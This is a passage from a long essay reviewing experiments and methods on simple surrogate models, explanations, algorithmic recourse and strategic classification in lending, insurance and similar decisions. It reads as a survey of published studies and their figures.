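Understanding the formula didn't make people use the model better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two features and the formula followed the model's estimates no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula. Both groups would have done better to follow the model more closely, since on average it was more accurate than they were.

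Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a serious error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this figure corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A hospital that gives doctors a surrogate tree could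 try asking for their own judgement first and flagging unusual patients.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with all eight features were the least able to predict the model, strayed furthest from its estimates and made the largest errors about ordinary apartments. Complexity therefore did the most harm when people could see it, which supports Páez's view that a lay reader needs a small model. The experiments don't show how much fidelity one should give up for a smaller model, because every version was perfectly faithful.

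### Features that people recognise

A model can have a simple form and still confuse its users. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who spend five to ten minutes on each report of possible abuse before deciding whether to investigate. Their model produced a risk score from 1 to 20 by simple addition of weighted facts about a family, but it used 461 features.

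The researchers tested several displays with 13 screeners and with 12 data or social scientists who had no screening experience. The screeners found a list of the factors behind each score helpful in 92% of their case reviews, but found a tool for what-if questions helpful in only 16%. Neither group ever said that a ranking of the factors that mattered most overall was helpful.

That seems to count against Páez's preference for global explanations, but only slightly. Unlike a tree or a rule list, a ranking doesn't show how factors combine. The screeners also had a few minutes to decide a case, and had said earlier that the ranking might be more useful in training. And the study recorded what people found helpful, not whether their understanding or decisions improved.

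Participants had more trouble with the features than with the arithmetic. One participant couldn't see why missing dates of birth for two parents should appear to protect a child. A child's age appeared both as a number and as a series of true-or-false age bands, so an age band could have a large effect while the age itself had almost none. Zytek and colleagues merged the duplicates, replaced "true" and "false" with plain statements about the child, and showed only ten factors at first.

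The researchers concluded that recognisable features may matter most to the people who use a model's predictions. This supports Páez's condition that a surrogate's features should stand for things its users know. But participants also complained that there were too many factors, so the study can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of size.

### Fidelity and trust

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested whether people trust a faithful explanation more than an unfaithful one. They recruited 327 people online and analysed the answers of 286. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or harmless, then labelled them again with a program's help. The program was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted either the four words that most influenced its answer, four random words, or none.

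The program's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. With the 76% program, people reported less trust when the highlights were random (an average of 2.2) than when they were faithful or absent (2.6 in both cases). With the 97% program, they reported the most trust when there were no highlights at all. Faithful highlights did not increase reported trust in either program.

Faithful explanations may have made people more willing to follow the program's errors, even though they reported less trust. When the 97% accurate program made a mistake that a participant had avoided the first time, people who saw faithful highlights switched to the wrong answer in 36% of cases, compared with 6% for those who saw no highlights. The evidence is thin because such an accurate program gave each person about one chance to follow an error, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural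 results ambiguous.

The 3% program also showed a weakness of self-report. It always gave the opposite answer to the 97% program, so anyone who noticed could have predicted it equally well by reversing the 97% program's answers. People still rated it about one point less predictable, seemingly because they confused predicting a program with agreeing with it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) ran a more direct test in *How do I fool you?*, using rule-based surrogates instead of highlighted words, which are not a surrogate. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model for bail decisions should use. The students most wanted it to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, and three surrogates for it. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one surrogate, chosen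 at random, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, which used race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

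The three surrogates differed in fidelity by less than two percentage points, but approval ranged from 10% to 88%. Each approval rate comes from only about ten students, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' comments confirmed that they mainly looked for race and gender. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, didn't prevent the mistake.

The misleading surrogates could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead if two facts always occur together, as high debt and overdue bills did in the earlier loan example.

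This result is a problem for Páez's two safeguards, reasonable fidelity and user studies. The last surrogate in the table had far higher fidelity than the debt rule, but a student could have answered every question about its rules correctly and still been wrong about whether the target model used race. A user study would reveal this mistake only if it included questions about the target model, such as whether a defendant of another race would have received the same decision.

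Letting readers ask for more explanations may help. Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, including how it treated people of different races and genders, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish how well this works, and readers have to think to ask about the right features.

### Who took part in the experiments

Most of these experiments tested people whom the model's decisions didn't affect, and several tested something other than a surrogate.

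| Experiment | Participants | Did the model decide about them? | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | 17 people without a computing background | Yes, it chose their songs | Surrogates or actual trees |
| Bastani and colleagues | 46 machine-learning students | No | Surrogates |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | 41 law students | No | Surrogates or the model |
| Lage and colleagues | 367 crowd workers | No | Handwritten rules |
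| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 crowd workers | No | The model, with or without its formula |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | 49 crowd workers | No | Rules from the model |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | 286 online volunteers | No | Highlighted words |
| Zytek and colleagues | 13 screeners and 12 non-experts | No | Factors behind a score |

Only the song experiment tested surrogates on lay people who were subject to the decisions, and the worst outcome for them was a song they disliked. The machine-learning students resemble the people who build models, and the law students are closer to an examiner than to a defendant. Crowd workers are more like the general public, but they have no stake in the result. More than 80% of the crowd workers in the heart-disease study were 30 or younger, while its models covered patients aged 60 and over.

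The experiments date from 2013 to 2023, so they also can't show whether people who have since become used to AI systems would read such explanations differently.

A rejected applicant might do better than these participants because she has more reason to concentrate, or worse because she has had no tutorial or practice questions. Her motivation may depend on whether she can do anything about the decision. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and others in which people with no direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any explanation of it.

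## How can a simple model help someone reverse a decision?

A rejected applicant may care little about how the bank's model works and a great deal about what to do next. Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, state the recourse problem for one person as choosing the action *a* that minimises

*c*(*a*, *x*), subject to *f*(*a*(*x*)) = 1

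Here *x* is the applicant's data, *a*(*x*) is her data after she acts, *c* measures how difficult the action is for her, and *f* is the target model, which outputs 1 for approval. She chooses from a set of feasible actions, which excludes changes such as becoming younger.

Suppose she could either pay £2,000 off a car loan, which would bring her debts below 40% of her income, or settle an overdue bill for £300. If the bank's model would approve her after either step, the solution is to settle the bill, which costs less. If it would approve her only with debts below 40% of her income, the solution is to pay down the loan. If no feasible action would lead to approval, she has no recourse.

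Advice from a surrogate can fail this condition, because *f* is the target model.

### Why 85% fidelity can mean 30% failure

Suppose the bank relies on the debt rule and tells all 300 rejected applicants to cut their debts below 40% of their income. The bank's model would then approve 210 of them.

| Rejected applicants | Number | Does the advice work? |
|---|---|---|
| Debts above 40%, and no other obstacle | 210 | Yes |
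| Debts above 40%, and another obstacle such as missed payments | 15 | No |
| Debts already within the limit | 75 | No, they have nothing to cut |

*Recourse loss* is the share of people for whom the recommended action fails to reverse the decision. Here it is 90 out of 300, or 30%, although the rule's fidelity is still 85%.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different people. Half of the rule's 150 disagreements concern people the bank approved, who need no advice. The other 75 concern people the bank rejected, and they make up 7.5% of all applicants but 25% of the rejected ones.

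The remaining 15 failures don't lower fidelity, because both models reject these applicants as they are now, which counts as agreement. The models disagree only about what would happen after the applicants paid down their debts. These 15 people also suffer the most from the advice, because they could spend months following it for nothing, while the 75 can see at once that it doesn't apply to them.

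At 85% fidelity, recourse loss could be anything from 0 to 100%. If all 150 disagreements had concerned approved applicants, all 300 rejected applicants would have had debts above 40%. Cutting those debts might have helped all of them, or none if the bank's model used only missed payments.

The usefulness of real surrogates varies almost as widely. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) used LIME's local formulas to apply a recourse method for linear models to complex ones. On records of 7,214 criminal defendants, the resulting advice reversed a neural network's prediction for 99.4% of those it had labelled high-risk. On German credit data, the same procedure worked for only 10.3% of the people a neural network had turned down and 26.3% of those a random forest had turned down. When the target model was itself linear and needed no surrogate, the method worked for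 everyone on all three data sets tested.

### Is one working action enough?

The obvious remedy is to test each recommendation on the target model before giving it to anyone. Páez thinks a global picture should come first, and regards such single answers as "piecemeal correlations" that don't generalise in any obvious way. He also points out that counterfactual methods can give drastically different answers after a small change in the input, and that there is no principled way to choose the measure of closeness they depend on.

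An applicant could reply that she doesn't need to generalise. If the bank reran its model on her application with the £300 bill settled and the model approved it, she can pay the bill and reapply without knowing anything else about the model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, similarly say that a main purpose of counterfactual explanations is to let people "act rather than just understand".

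*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) gives an example from hiring. A job applicant learns from a counterfactual that she would have got an interview if her CV had included the programming language Python. A list of importance scores might rank Python below several other features, even though changing those others wouldn't alter the decision. With only the scores, she may not know what to change. This is less of a problem for Páez's trees, which show combinations of features that lead to a different outcome.

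The instability Páez mentions also matters less once the bank has checked its advice. Two nearly identical applicants might receive different recommendations, but both recommendations would work. The applicants could still complain if one recommendation was much harder to follow.

Páez's argument is strongest when the applicant can't do what the bank recommends, or when her circumstances change before she reapplies, because she learns little about the alternatives from knowing that one change would have worked. A bank could help by offering several actions that it has checked. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, tested methods that look for up to five options per person. On German credit data, the options found by one of these methods, DiCE, were all different and all worked, for both a linear model and a neural network. A list like this provides some of the flexibility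 of a general picture without the errors of a surrogate. It doesn't help someone whose best option is missing from the list, unless she can also try out changes of her own.

### How well published methods hold up

Checking can prevent bad advice only if the bank has good advice to give instead. *Recourse Bench* compares 27 published methods for finding recourse across roughly 200 combinations of method, data set and model. It measures validity as the share of people for whom a method finds a change that reverses the prediction.

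Many methods did much worse when the target model was more complex. Ahmed and colleagues could run 22 methods on both a linear model and a small neural network using the COMPAS data, the defendants' records from the LIME experiment. Eighteen of the 22 found a working change for everyone with the linear model, but only eight did with the network. The success rate of CFVAE, which generates realistic alternative records, fell from 100% to 38%.

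LARR's success rate fell from 100% to zero. LARR fits a linear surrogate near the person's case and searches that surrogate for a change that would reverse the decision, so its success depends on how closely the surrogate matches the network there. RBR also uses a local surrogate but still worked for everyone, so the failure doesn't apply to all such methods. LARR also succeeded for 78% of people when the network judged credit applications. Each test included at most 50 people and used the methods' published settings, so better tuning might have changed some results.

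Ahmed and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results that each method's developers had reported. They fully reproduced every empirical claim they tested for only three methods, APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace. Many of the others received only a partial verdict because the original code or data were unavailable, or because a full test would have taken too long. A method can also pass this test and still be unreliable on other data. CFVAE matched its developers' figures in all 32 comparisons on one data set but failed for 62% of people on another.

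A bank can check its recommendations against its current model and withhold any that don't work, but it can't check them against a model it hasn't trained yet. *Recourse Bench* includes seven methods intended to find changes that will still work after the model is updated. Ahmed and colleagues applied them to a neural network trained on one set of German credit records, then tested the recommended changes on a network trained on a related set. All of LARR's recommendations still worked, while for each of the other six methods, between 34% and 76% did. An applicant who needs a year to pay off her debts may therefore need both a method that allows for model updates and a promise from the bank to honour its advice.

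### Simplifying the advice instead of the model

Individual recommendations, like LIME's formulas, don't provide an overview. A *recourse summary* is a short set of rules that assigns one recommended action to each group of rejected people. The table shows three summaries that the bank might consider, with invented figures for the last two.

| Summary | Applicants approved afterwards | Recourse loss |
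|---|---|---|
| Everyone cuts debts below 40% | 210 | 30% |
| Those with debts above 40% cut them, and the others clear missed payments | 270 | 10% |
| Everyone does both | 285 | 5% |

The last summary works for the most people, but many of them would do more than they need to. The one above it requires less effort but has twice the recourse loss. Which is better depends on how hard each action is.

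A recourse summary simplifies the advice rather than predicting the target model's decisions, so it isn't a surrogate in the strict sense. The analyst measures its errors by running every altered application through the target model. In the general formula for building a surrogate, *L* then measures how often the advice fails and how hard it is to follow, instead of disagreement with the target's decisions.

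Rawal and Lakkaraju introduced recourse summaries in 2020 with AReS, which produces two levels of rules. An outer rule picks out a group, such as women under 30, and inner rules match a person's current situation to a change, such as "if you have missed payments and a short-term contract, clear the payments". The algorithm looks for a set of rules that covers many people, rarely fails and requires small changes to features that are easy to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju allowed at most 20 rules in their experiments.

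AReS needs a number for how hard each feature is to change. Experts would struggle to supply one, so Rawal and Lakkaraju propose asking them to compare features in pairs. If β₁ and β₂ are the costs of two features, the model assumes that experts will call the first one harder to change with probability

*e*^β₁ / (*e*^β₁ + *e*^β₂)

If 80% of the people asked thought income was harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the cost of changing income would be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. But Rawal and Lakkaraju used random comparisons in their experiments, so the costs they report don't measure how hard anyone would find the advice to follow.

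The advice from AReS worked for 40% to 100% of people, depending on the data and the target model. The success rate stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules, which suggests that a short, readable summary can work almost as well as a long one. The rate was lowest for a random forest on the German credit data, where every rival method did worse.

The summaries also helped people spot discrimination. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others, and showed 21 participants either an AReS summary or averages of individual recommendations. Of those shown the summary, 90% noticed the bias, compared with 20% of those shown the averages. In a further test with 36 people and a biased neural network, the figures were 89% and 44%, but the two formats did equally well with a biased logistic regression. AReS is meant for people who vet a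 model before an organisation uses it. Rawal and Lakkaraju advise showing each rule's success rate next to the rule, which would be just as useful to an applicant deciding whether to follow it.

### One action for each branch of a tree

Under AReS, someone can match several rules or none. *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using a decision tree with an action at each end point, so everyone gets exactly one action.

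The main example is a model that predicts which employees will resign. An employer that optimised its response for each person separately might raise one salesperson's salary and transfer another to human resources, and the second could reasonably ask why. If the employer used a decision tree, it could point to the questions in the tree that the two employees answered differently. Here the employer carries out the action, so the tree's advice is for the decision-maker rather than the decision subject.

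The best tree minimises

average of (cost + γ × failure) + λ × (number of end points)

where failure is 1 if the action doesn't work for a person and 0 if it does. The weight γ determines how bad a failure is compared with a costly action, and λ is again the price of complexity. Kanamori and colleagues prove that the best tree has at most (γ + λ)/λ end points. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.1, for instance, it could have no more than 11.

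The algorithm starts with a tree and randomly edits its questions, so it may miss the best tree. For employees whose data it hadn't used to build the tree, the tree's actions required smaller changes than those from AReS (0.38 against 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they failed slightly more often (32% against 30%). In a user test, people correctly answered all of the questions about the tree and 95% of those about AReS.

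### SOGAR's set of best trade-offs

Both methods require an analyst to choose the weights before the search begins, and to start again if they dislike the result. Chatzis and colleagues remove this step in SOGAR, which also produces trees with one action per end point. It finds the *Pareto front*, which is the set of all allowed trees where lowering either cost or recourse loss would mean raising the other. The bank's three summaries would all be on the front if they were the only options, since each step down the table reduces failures but requires more effort.

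SOGAR measures the difficulty of an action by the largest percentile shift it requires. Suppose an applicant would move from the 60th percentile to the 20th by clearing her missed payments, and from the 80th to the 70th by cutting her debts. The difficulty of doing both is 0.40, the larger of the two shifts. Using percentiles makes changes to income comparable with changes to debt, but counting only the largest shift means that smaller changes add nothing to the measured difficulty. The measure also treats every ten-percentile move as equally hard, though few applicants would agree.

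To keep the summaries short, Chatzis and colleagues allow at most three levels of questions, seven end points and three changes per action. Actions can't change features such as age, race and gender. The method tries every allowed action on every rejected person, with over 100,000 actions for some data sets, and stores the cost and whether it worked. It builds trees from the bottom up by combining the best options for each branch. It can discard an option as soon as another is better for the same people, because adding the costs and failures from the rest of the tree can't reverse that comparison.

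Chatzis and colleagues compared SOGAR with five rivals on four data sets and three kinds of model. They scored each method by adding its average cost to its recourse loss, and SOGAR had the lowest total for all 12 combinations of data set and model. The table compares SOGAR with the rival that had the lowest total on LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees. GLANCE starts with many small groups of people and merges those that are similar or need similar actions.

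| Data set | SOGAR cost | SOGAR recourse loss | Best rival | Rival cost | Rival recourse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee resignations | 0.30 | 7% | GLANCE | 0.62 | 8% |
| German credit | 0.11 | 3% | Counterfactual explanation tree | 0.13 | 31% |
| Bank marketing | 0.19 | 6% | Counterfactual explanation tree | 0.60 | 1% |
| Adult income | 0.35 | 17% | GLANCE | 0.93 | Under 1% |

SOGAR does better on both measures on the first two data sets. On the other two, the rival's advice fails less often but requires far larger changes, so the ranking depends on treating a failure as equal to a shift across a feature's whole range. The comparison also favours SOGAR because Chatzis and colleagues picked the tree with the lowest total from all those it produced, whereas each rival produced a single solution. *Recourse Bench* doesn't cover recourse summaries, so it provides no independent check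 of these figures.

SOGAR's most useful result for designing simple advice comes from tests of even simpler summaries. Chatzis and colleagues allowed only two levels of questions, and so at most four groups, in one test and only two changes per action in another. The table shows recourse loss for LightGBM.

| Data set | Standard limits | Two levels of questions | Two changes per action |
|---|---|---|---|
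| Employee resignations | 7% | 12% | 17% |
| German credit | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Bank marketing | 6% | 8% | 22% |
| Adult income | 17% | 20% | 44% |

Using fewer groups did much less harm than simplifying what each group had to do. Adding a fourth level of questions also helped little and, on the Adult data, increased the running time from about 20 minutes to more than four hours. A bank that wants to shorten its advice should therefore probably merge groups before it removes steps. But the cost measure gives little weight to extra steps, so an applicant might still prefer a shorter list that is less likely to work.

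### Comparing the advice for women and men

Chatzis and colleagues also used SOGAR to check a model for bias. The model uses census data, the Adult dataset, to predict whether a person has a high income, so its predictions were not decisions on applications. The model gave the unfavourable prediction, low income, to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men.

SOGAR produced 4,142 trees for the people with unfavourable predictions. In 96.4% of these trees, the total of cost and recourse loss was higher for women than for men. The average gap was 0.093, of which 0.070 came from recourse loss and 0.023 from cost. Women were more likely to receive the unfavourable prediction, and those who did generally got worse advice for reversing it.

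The gap was smallest at the two ends of the Pareto front. Recourse loss was lower for women in the trees that rarely failed anyone. Methods such as GLANCE produce a single summary from that region, so an auditor using one of them would underestimate the disparity. A company could also choose to publish one of the few summaries in which women did no worse, but an auditor with the full set could see that it was unusual. Chatzis and colleagues warn that the gap may partly reflect who is in the data, and that an audit shouldn't rely on SOGAR alone.

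### When one change causes another

All these methods test an altered record and rely on the assumption that a person who acts on the advice will end up with that record. In practice, changing one feature often changes others. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, so her total is $200,000. Under a counterfactual that changes only her salary, she would need to earn $100,000.

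But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. The effect of a smaller raise can then be worked out as follows.

1. Thirty per cent of her present salary is $22,500, so $2,500 of her savings must come from elsewhere. Assume that this amount stays the same.
2. Raise her salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate her savings as 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, which is $28,000.
4. Recalculate her total as $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

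A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, though the counterfactual specified $25,000. Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the easiest *action* that would lead to approval once all its effects are counted, instead of the nearest record that the model would approve.

Ignoring such connections can also make advice too optimistic. In an example adapted from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026), a bank lends to people whose income exceeds their spending by at least £10,000, and an applicant's margin is £5,000. If her spending stayed the same, she would need to earn £5,000 more. If she spends a share α of any extra income, she needs a raise of £5,000/(1 − α). That is £10,000 if she spends half of the extra income and £25,000 if she spends 80%, and no raise is enough if she spends all of it.

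Recourse loss has the same problem. SOGAR's 3% recourse loss on the German credit data means the model would reject 3% of the edited records. The share of people who would be rejected after following the advice could be higher or lower, depending on what else changed when they acted.

To calculate these side effects, an analyst needs equations for how the features affect one another, and usually nobody knows them. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. An analyst who knows only which features affect which others can still look for actions that will probably work. One of their methods looks for such actions by estimating an action's average effect on people similar to the applicant.

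Even the right equations wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, because a person's circumstances change between attempts. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who fails an exam and is encouraged to attend her teachers' office hours before retaking it two weeks later. Her ability will be much the same, but she may be sleeping better or worse and be more or less stressed. Attending office hours might therefore have been enough for her to pass the first exam but not the second. Plečko and colleagues propose using records of the same people before and after they act to learn how much such conditions vary. Banks could collect these records whenever someone reapplies, although people who reapply may differ from those who give up. *Recourse Bench* doesn't yet include methods based on causal models, so there is less independent evidence about how well they work.

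### When the prediction improves but the outcome doesn't

A loan applicant gets what she wants once the bank's model approves her, but a low-risk label from the diabetes forest does little for a patient whose health stays the same.

In some older patients, abdominal pain made the forest more likely to predict low risk. A search for the smallest change that would give another patient a different label might therefore recommend adding abdominal pain to her record. Adding it would change the forest's prediction, so the recourse loss would be zero, but it would do nothing for her health.

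*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models each action as having two separate effects, one on a person's features and one on the true outcome. Opening dummy credit cards, for example, can raise a credit score without making the borrower any more likely to repay.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) proposes recommending only actions that improve the outcome itself, and adjusting the predictor so that it accepts people who improve. This would serve the patient much better than changing the label. But it requires the most knowledge, because the analyst has to know what causes diabetes as well as what the forest uses to predict it.

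## What happens when people change their behaviour to suit the simple model?

If the bank publishes the debt rule, some applicants will find ways to meet the 40% limit without becoming more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a pupil's home is closely correlated with success at school. But if parents knew that an admissions model used this number, they could fill an attic with unread books, making the number a much worse predictor.

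Hardt and colleagues treat *strategic classification* as a game with two moves. First, the decision-maker publishes a rule. Each person then looks for the least burdensome change to her data that would get her accepted, and makes it if the benefit of acceptance to her outweighs the burden. The decision-maker aims to give each person the decision she deserved based on her original data.

Suppose the bank wants to lend to everyone whose real debts are below 40% of their income, and to nobody else. Applicants can hide debt by moving it to a relative for a month, which costs them £100 per percentage point, and a loan is worth £500 to them. If the bank publishes a limit of 40%, applicants with debts of up to 45% will hide enough to qualify. If the bank foresees this, it can publish a limit of 35% instead. Applicants with real debts below 40% can still qualify for less than £500, but everyone else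 would have to spend at least as much as the loan is worth to them.

The bank's decisions are now all correct, but an applicant with debts of 38% has to spend £300 on a pointless transfer to get a loan she already deserved. The *social burden* is the average cost to qualified people of making sure they are accepted.

### Gaming and improvement

*Gaming* changes the decision but not the outcome it is meant to predict, while *improvement* changes both. The table shows three ways an applicant could get her recorded debts below the limit.

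| What she does | Bank's decision | Her chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Pays £2,000 off her car loan | Approval | Rises |
| Moves £2,000 of debt to her brother for a month | Approval | Unchanged |
| Has a stranger's £2,000 debt removed from her credit record | Approval | Unchanged, but the bank had underestimated it |

All three leave the same figures on her application, so the bank can't tell them apart without checking. The second is gaming. The third corrects a mistake, which makes the decision better, so it isn't gaming as Cofone and Strandburg (2026) use the word in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They reserve it for behaviour that gets people decisions they don't deserve.

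Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing a criterion seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The criterion is a loose enough stand-in for what the bank really wants to know.
- People can change the feature in question.
- The change is cheap enough to be worth making.
- The change improves their data without improving their real eligibility.

The debt rule meets all four if the bank doesn't look for transfers. A rule based on age would fail the second. Cofone and Strandburg add that when a model uses many variables, people usually can't tell which combination of changes would help them. A toy surrogate is meant to remove that obstacle, so it can help people who want to game the model as well as those who want to improve.

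### When a surrogate promises too much

In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, everyone sees the real rule. People who see only a surrogate may pay for a change that disappoints them. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, analyse this risk using car insurance, where a lower score is better because it means a lower premium. If *g* is the insurer's model and a customer changes her data from *x*₀ to *x* at a cost of *c*, her true net gain is

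*g*(*x*₀) − *g*(*x*) − *c*

But she can't see *g*. She sees the surrogate *f*, so she chooses the change that maximises *f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*) − *c*.

Suppose the surrogate indicates that a £20 tracking device would cut a customer's premium by £30. She buys the device, expecting to gain £10, but the insurer's model cuts her premium by only £10, so she loses £10.

Vo and colleagues prove that a surrogate can be safe for customers with every possible set of costs only if

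*f*(*x*₀) − *f*(*x*) ≤ *g*(*x*₀) − *g*(*x*)

for every *x* that lowers the true score. In other words, the surrogate must never overstate the gain. The tracking device breaks this condition because 30 is more than 10.

The proof describes a customer who loses money when the surrogate overstates the gain from some change. The change costs her more than it really saves but less than the surrogate predicts, and every other change is too expensive for her, so she makes this one and loses money. A customer who could get the device for £5 would still gain from it, so breaking the condition can harm some customers but doesn't harm all of them.

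The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only changes that lower the true score. Suppose the surrogate also predicts a £5 discount for buying a £3 dashboard camera, but the insurer's model doesn't take cameras into account. A customer who buys one loses £3, and the condition doesn't rule this out. Vo and colleagues prove that a surrogate is safe if the inequality holds for every possible change, including those that raise the true score or leave it the same.

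This difference is crucial for yes-or-no decisions such as loans. If a refusal scores 1 and an approval scores 0, any change that gets a refused applicant approved has a true gain of 1. A yes-or-no surrogate can't predict a gain above 1, so it always meets the necessary condition. The harm comes entirely from changes after which the surrogate predicts approval but the bank would still refuse. The debt rule misled 15 applicants in this way in the earlier example.

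An analyst can prevent this by making the surrogate pessimistic. Suppose the bank would approve any application with debts below 30% and no missed payments, as well as many that don't meet these conditions. A surrogate that predicts approval only when both conditions hold might match just 75% of the bank's decisions, compared with 85% for the debt rule, but the bank would never refuse anyone who met both conditions. Fidelity doesn't reflect this advantage because it treats wrongly predicted approvals and wrongly predicted refusals as equally bad. However, the pessimistic rule would lead some applicants to pay off more debt than they needed to, and others to give up.

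### The simulation

Many common surrogates can overstate how much a person would gain by changing their behaviour. A Taylor surrogate copies the target's value and slope at a person's current position, and sometimes its curvature. In an example from Vo and colleagues, the insurer's model is *g*(*x*) = *x*², and a customer at *x* = 5 has a score of 25. The tangent line at that point is *f*(*x*) = 10*x* − 25. Moving to *x* = 2 would cost her 27. The line predicts that her score would fall by 30, to −5, but it would fall by only 21, to 4. After subtracting the cost, she would expect to gain 3 but would lose 6.

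The line overstates the gain because it rises as much with every step as with the first, while the real curve has diminishing returns. If later steps helped more than the first, such a line would understate the gain and nobody would lose by following it.

Vo and colleagues then simulated 100 people, using *g*(*x*) = *x*⁴ − *x*² + 1 as the target. Each person started fairly near zero and incurred a penalty of between 1 and 1.2 times the square of the distance moved. Following Taylor surrogates with curvature made 49% of them worse off, and following LIME's linear formulas made 95% worse off. Recommendations whose results were calculated with the target itself made nobody worse off.

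Following one simulated person shows what can go wrong. Suppose she starts at 0.1 and pays 1.1 times the squared distance.

1. The Taylor surrogate makes a move to about 0.71 look best. It predicts that her score will fall by 0.47.
2. The move costs her 0.41, so she expects to gain 0.06.
3. Her score really falls by 0.24, so she loses 0.17.

The surrogate predicted a final score of 0.52, although the target never goes below 0.75.

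The percentages depend heavily on this set-up. Near zero, the gain the surrogate predicts grows with distance almost as fast as the cost, so people make long moves for a small expected net gain. Higher costs would have kept them closer to their starting points, where the surrogate is more accurate. The simulation also used only one artificial function with a single feature, and the simulated people trusted their surrogates completely. The proof applies to rule lists and trees too, but the simulation didn't test them, so it doesn't show how often a toy surrogate would mislead people.

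People don't follow even a correct formula perfectly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias grew when the model had more features or more unequal weights. Suppose £100 spent on reducing debt adds six points to a credit score, and £100 added to savings adds four. An applicant who needs 12 points should spend £200 on her debts, but if she thinks savings matter more, she will put £300 into savings to gain the same 12 points.

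Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can leave the lender worse off than it would be with perfectly rational applicants. This can happen if many creditworthy people do too little to qualify while many others do more than enough.

### Recommending a checked action instead

As an alternative, Vo and colleagues favour telling each person about one possible change and the score the real model would give her afterwards. They call this an action recommendation, a category that includes counterfactual explanations. The insurance customer would learn that the tracking device saves £10. Since she knows it costs £20, she would turn it down.

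These recommendations left no simulated person worse off, even though Vo and colleagues generated them at random. This was guaranteed because the simulated people accepted a recommendation only if its known benefit at least covered its cost, and they never tried anything that the recommendation didn't mention. Vo and colleagues consider this second restriction realistic where each attempt is expensive, such as a loan application that triggers a fee and a credit check. It is less realistic for an insurer with a free online quote form. A customer who learns that driving 2,000 fewer miles a year would lower her premium may well try 1,500, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes that weren't recommended.

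Vo and colleagues also prove that recommendations can produce any harmless response that a surrogate could, if the decision-maker knows enough to group people who would respond the same way. Without that knowledge, recommendations can be more restrictive. Three customers with identical records but different budgets might choose three different changes after seeing a surrogate, whereas with a single recommendation they can only accept it or do nothing. An insurer could ask customers beforehand whether they would prefer a driving course or a tracking device. It could also offer several options, and *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) extends the framework to any number of options.

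"Harmless" here means only that the customer ends up no worse off than if she had done nothing. An insurer could recommend a £9 course that saves her £10 without mentioning a £1 form that would also save her £10. It may have reason to do this, since it can choose recommendations that serve its own aims. When Vo and colleagues designed recommendations to make a credit model more accurate, its F1 score on simulated applicants was 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for ordinary counterfactuals, but the share of applicants who followed the advice fell from 100% to 84%.

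Vo and colleagues distinguish an explanation's *strategic* role, guiding people towards beneficial actions, from its *epistemic* role, helping them understand a model. Recommendations mainly serve the strategic role, while Páez wants toy surrogates to serve both. The no-overstatement condition shows that a surrogate can be roughly right about how a model works and still be a bad guide to action.

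### Does secrecy protect the bank?

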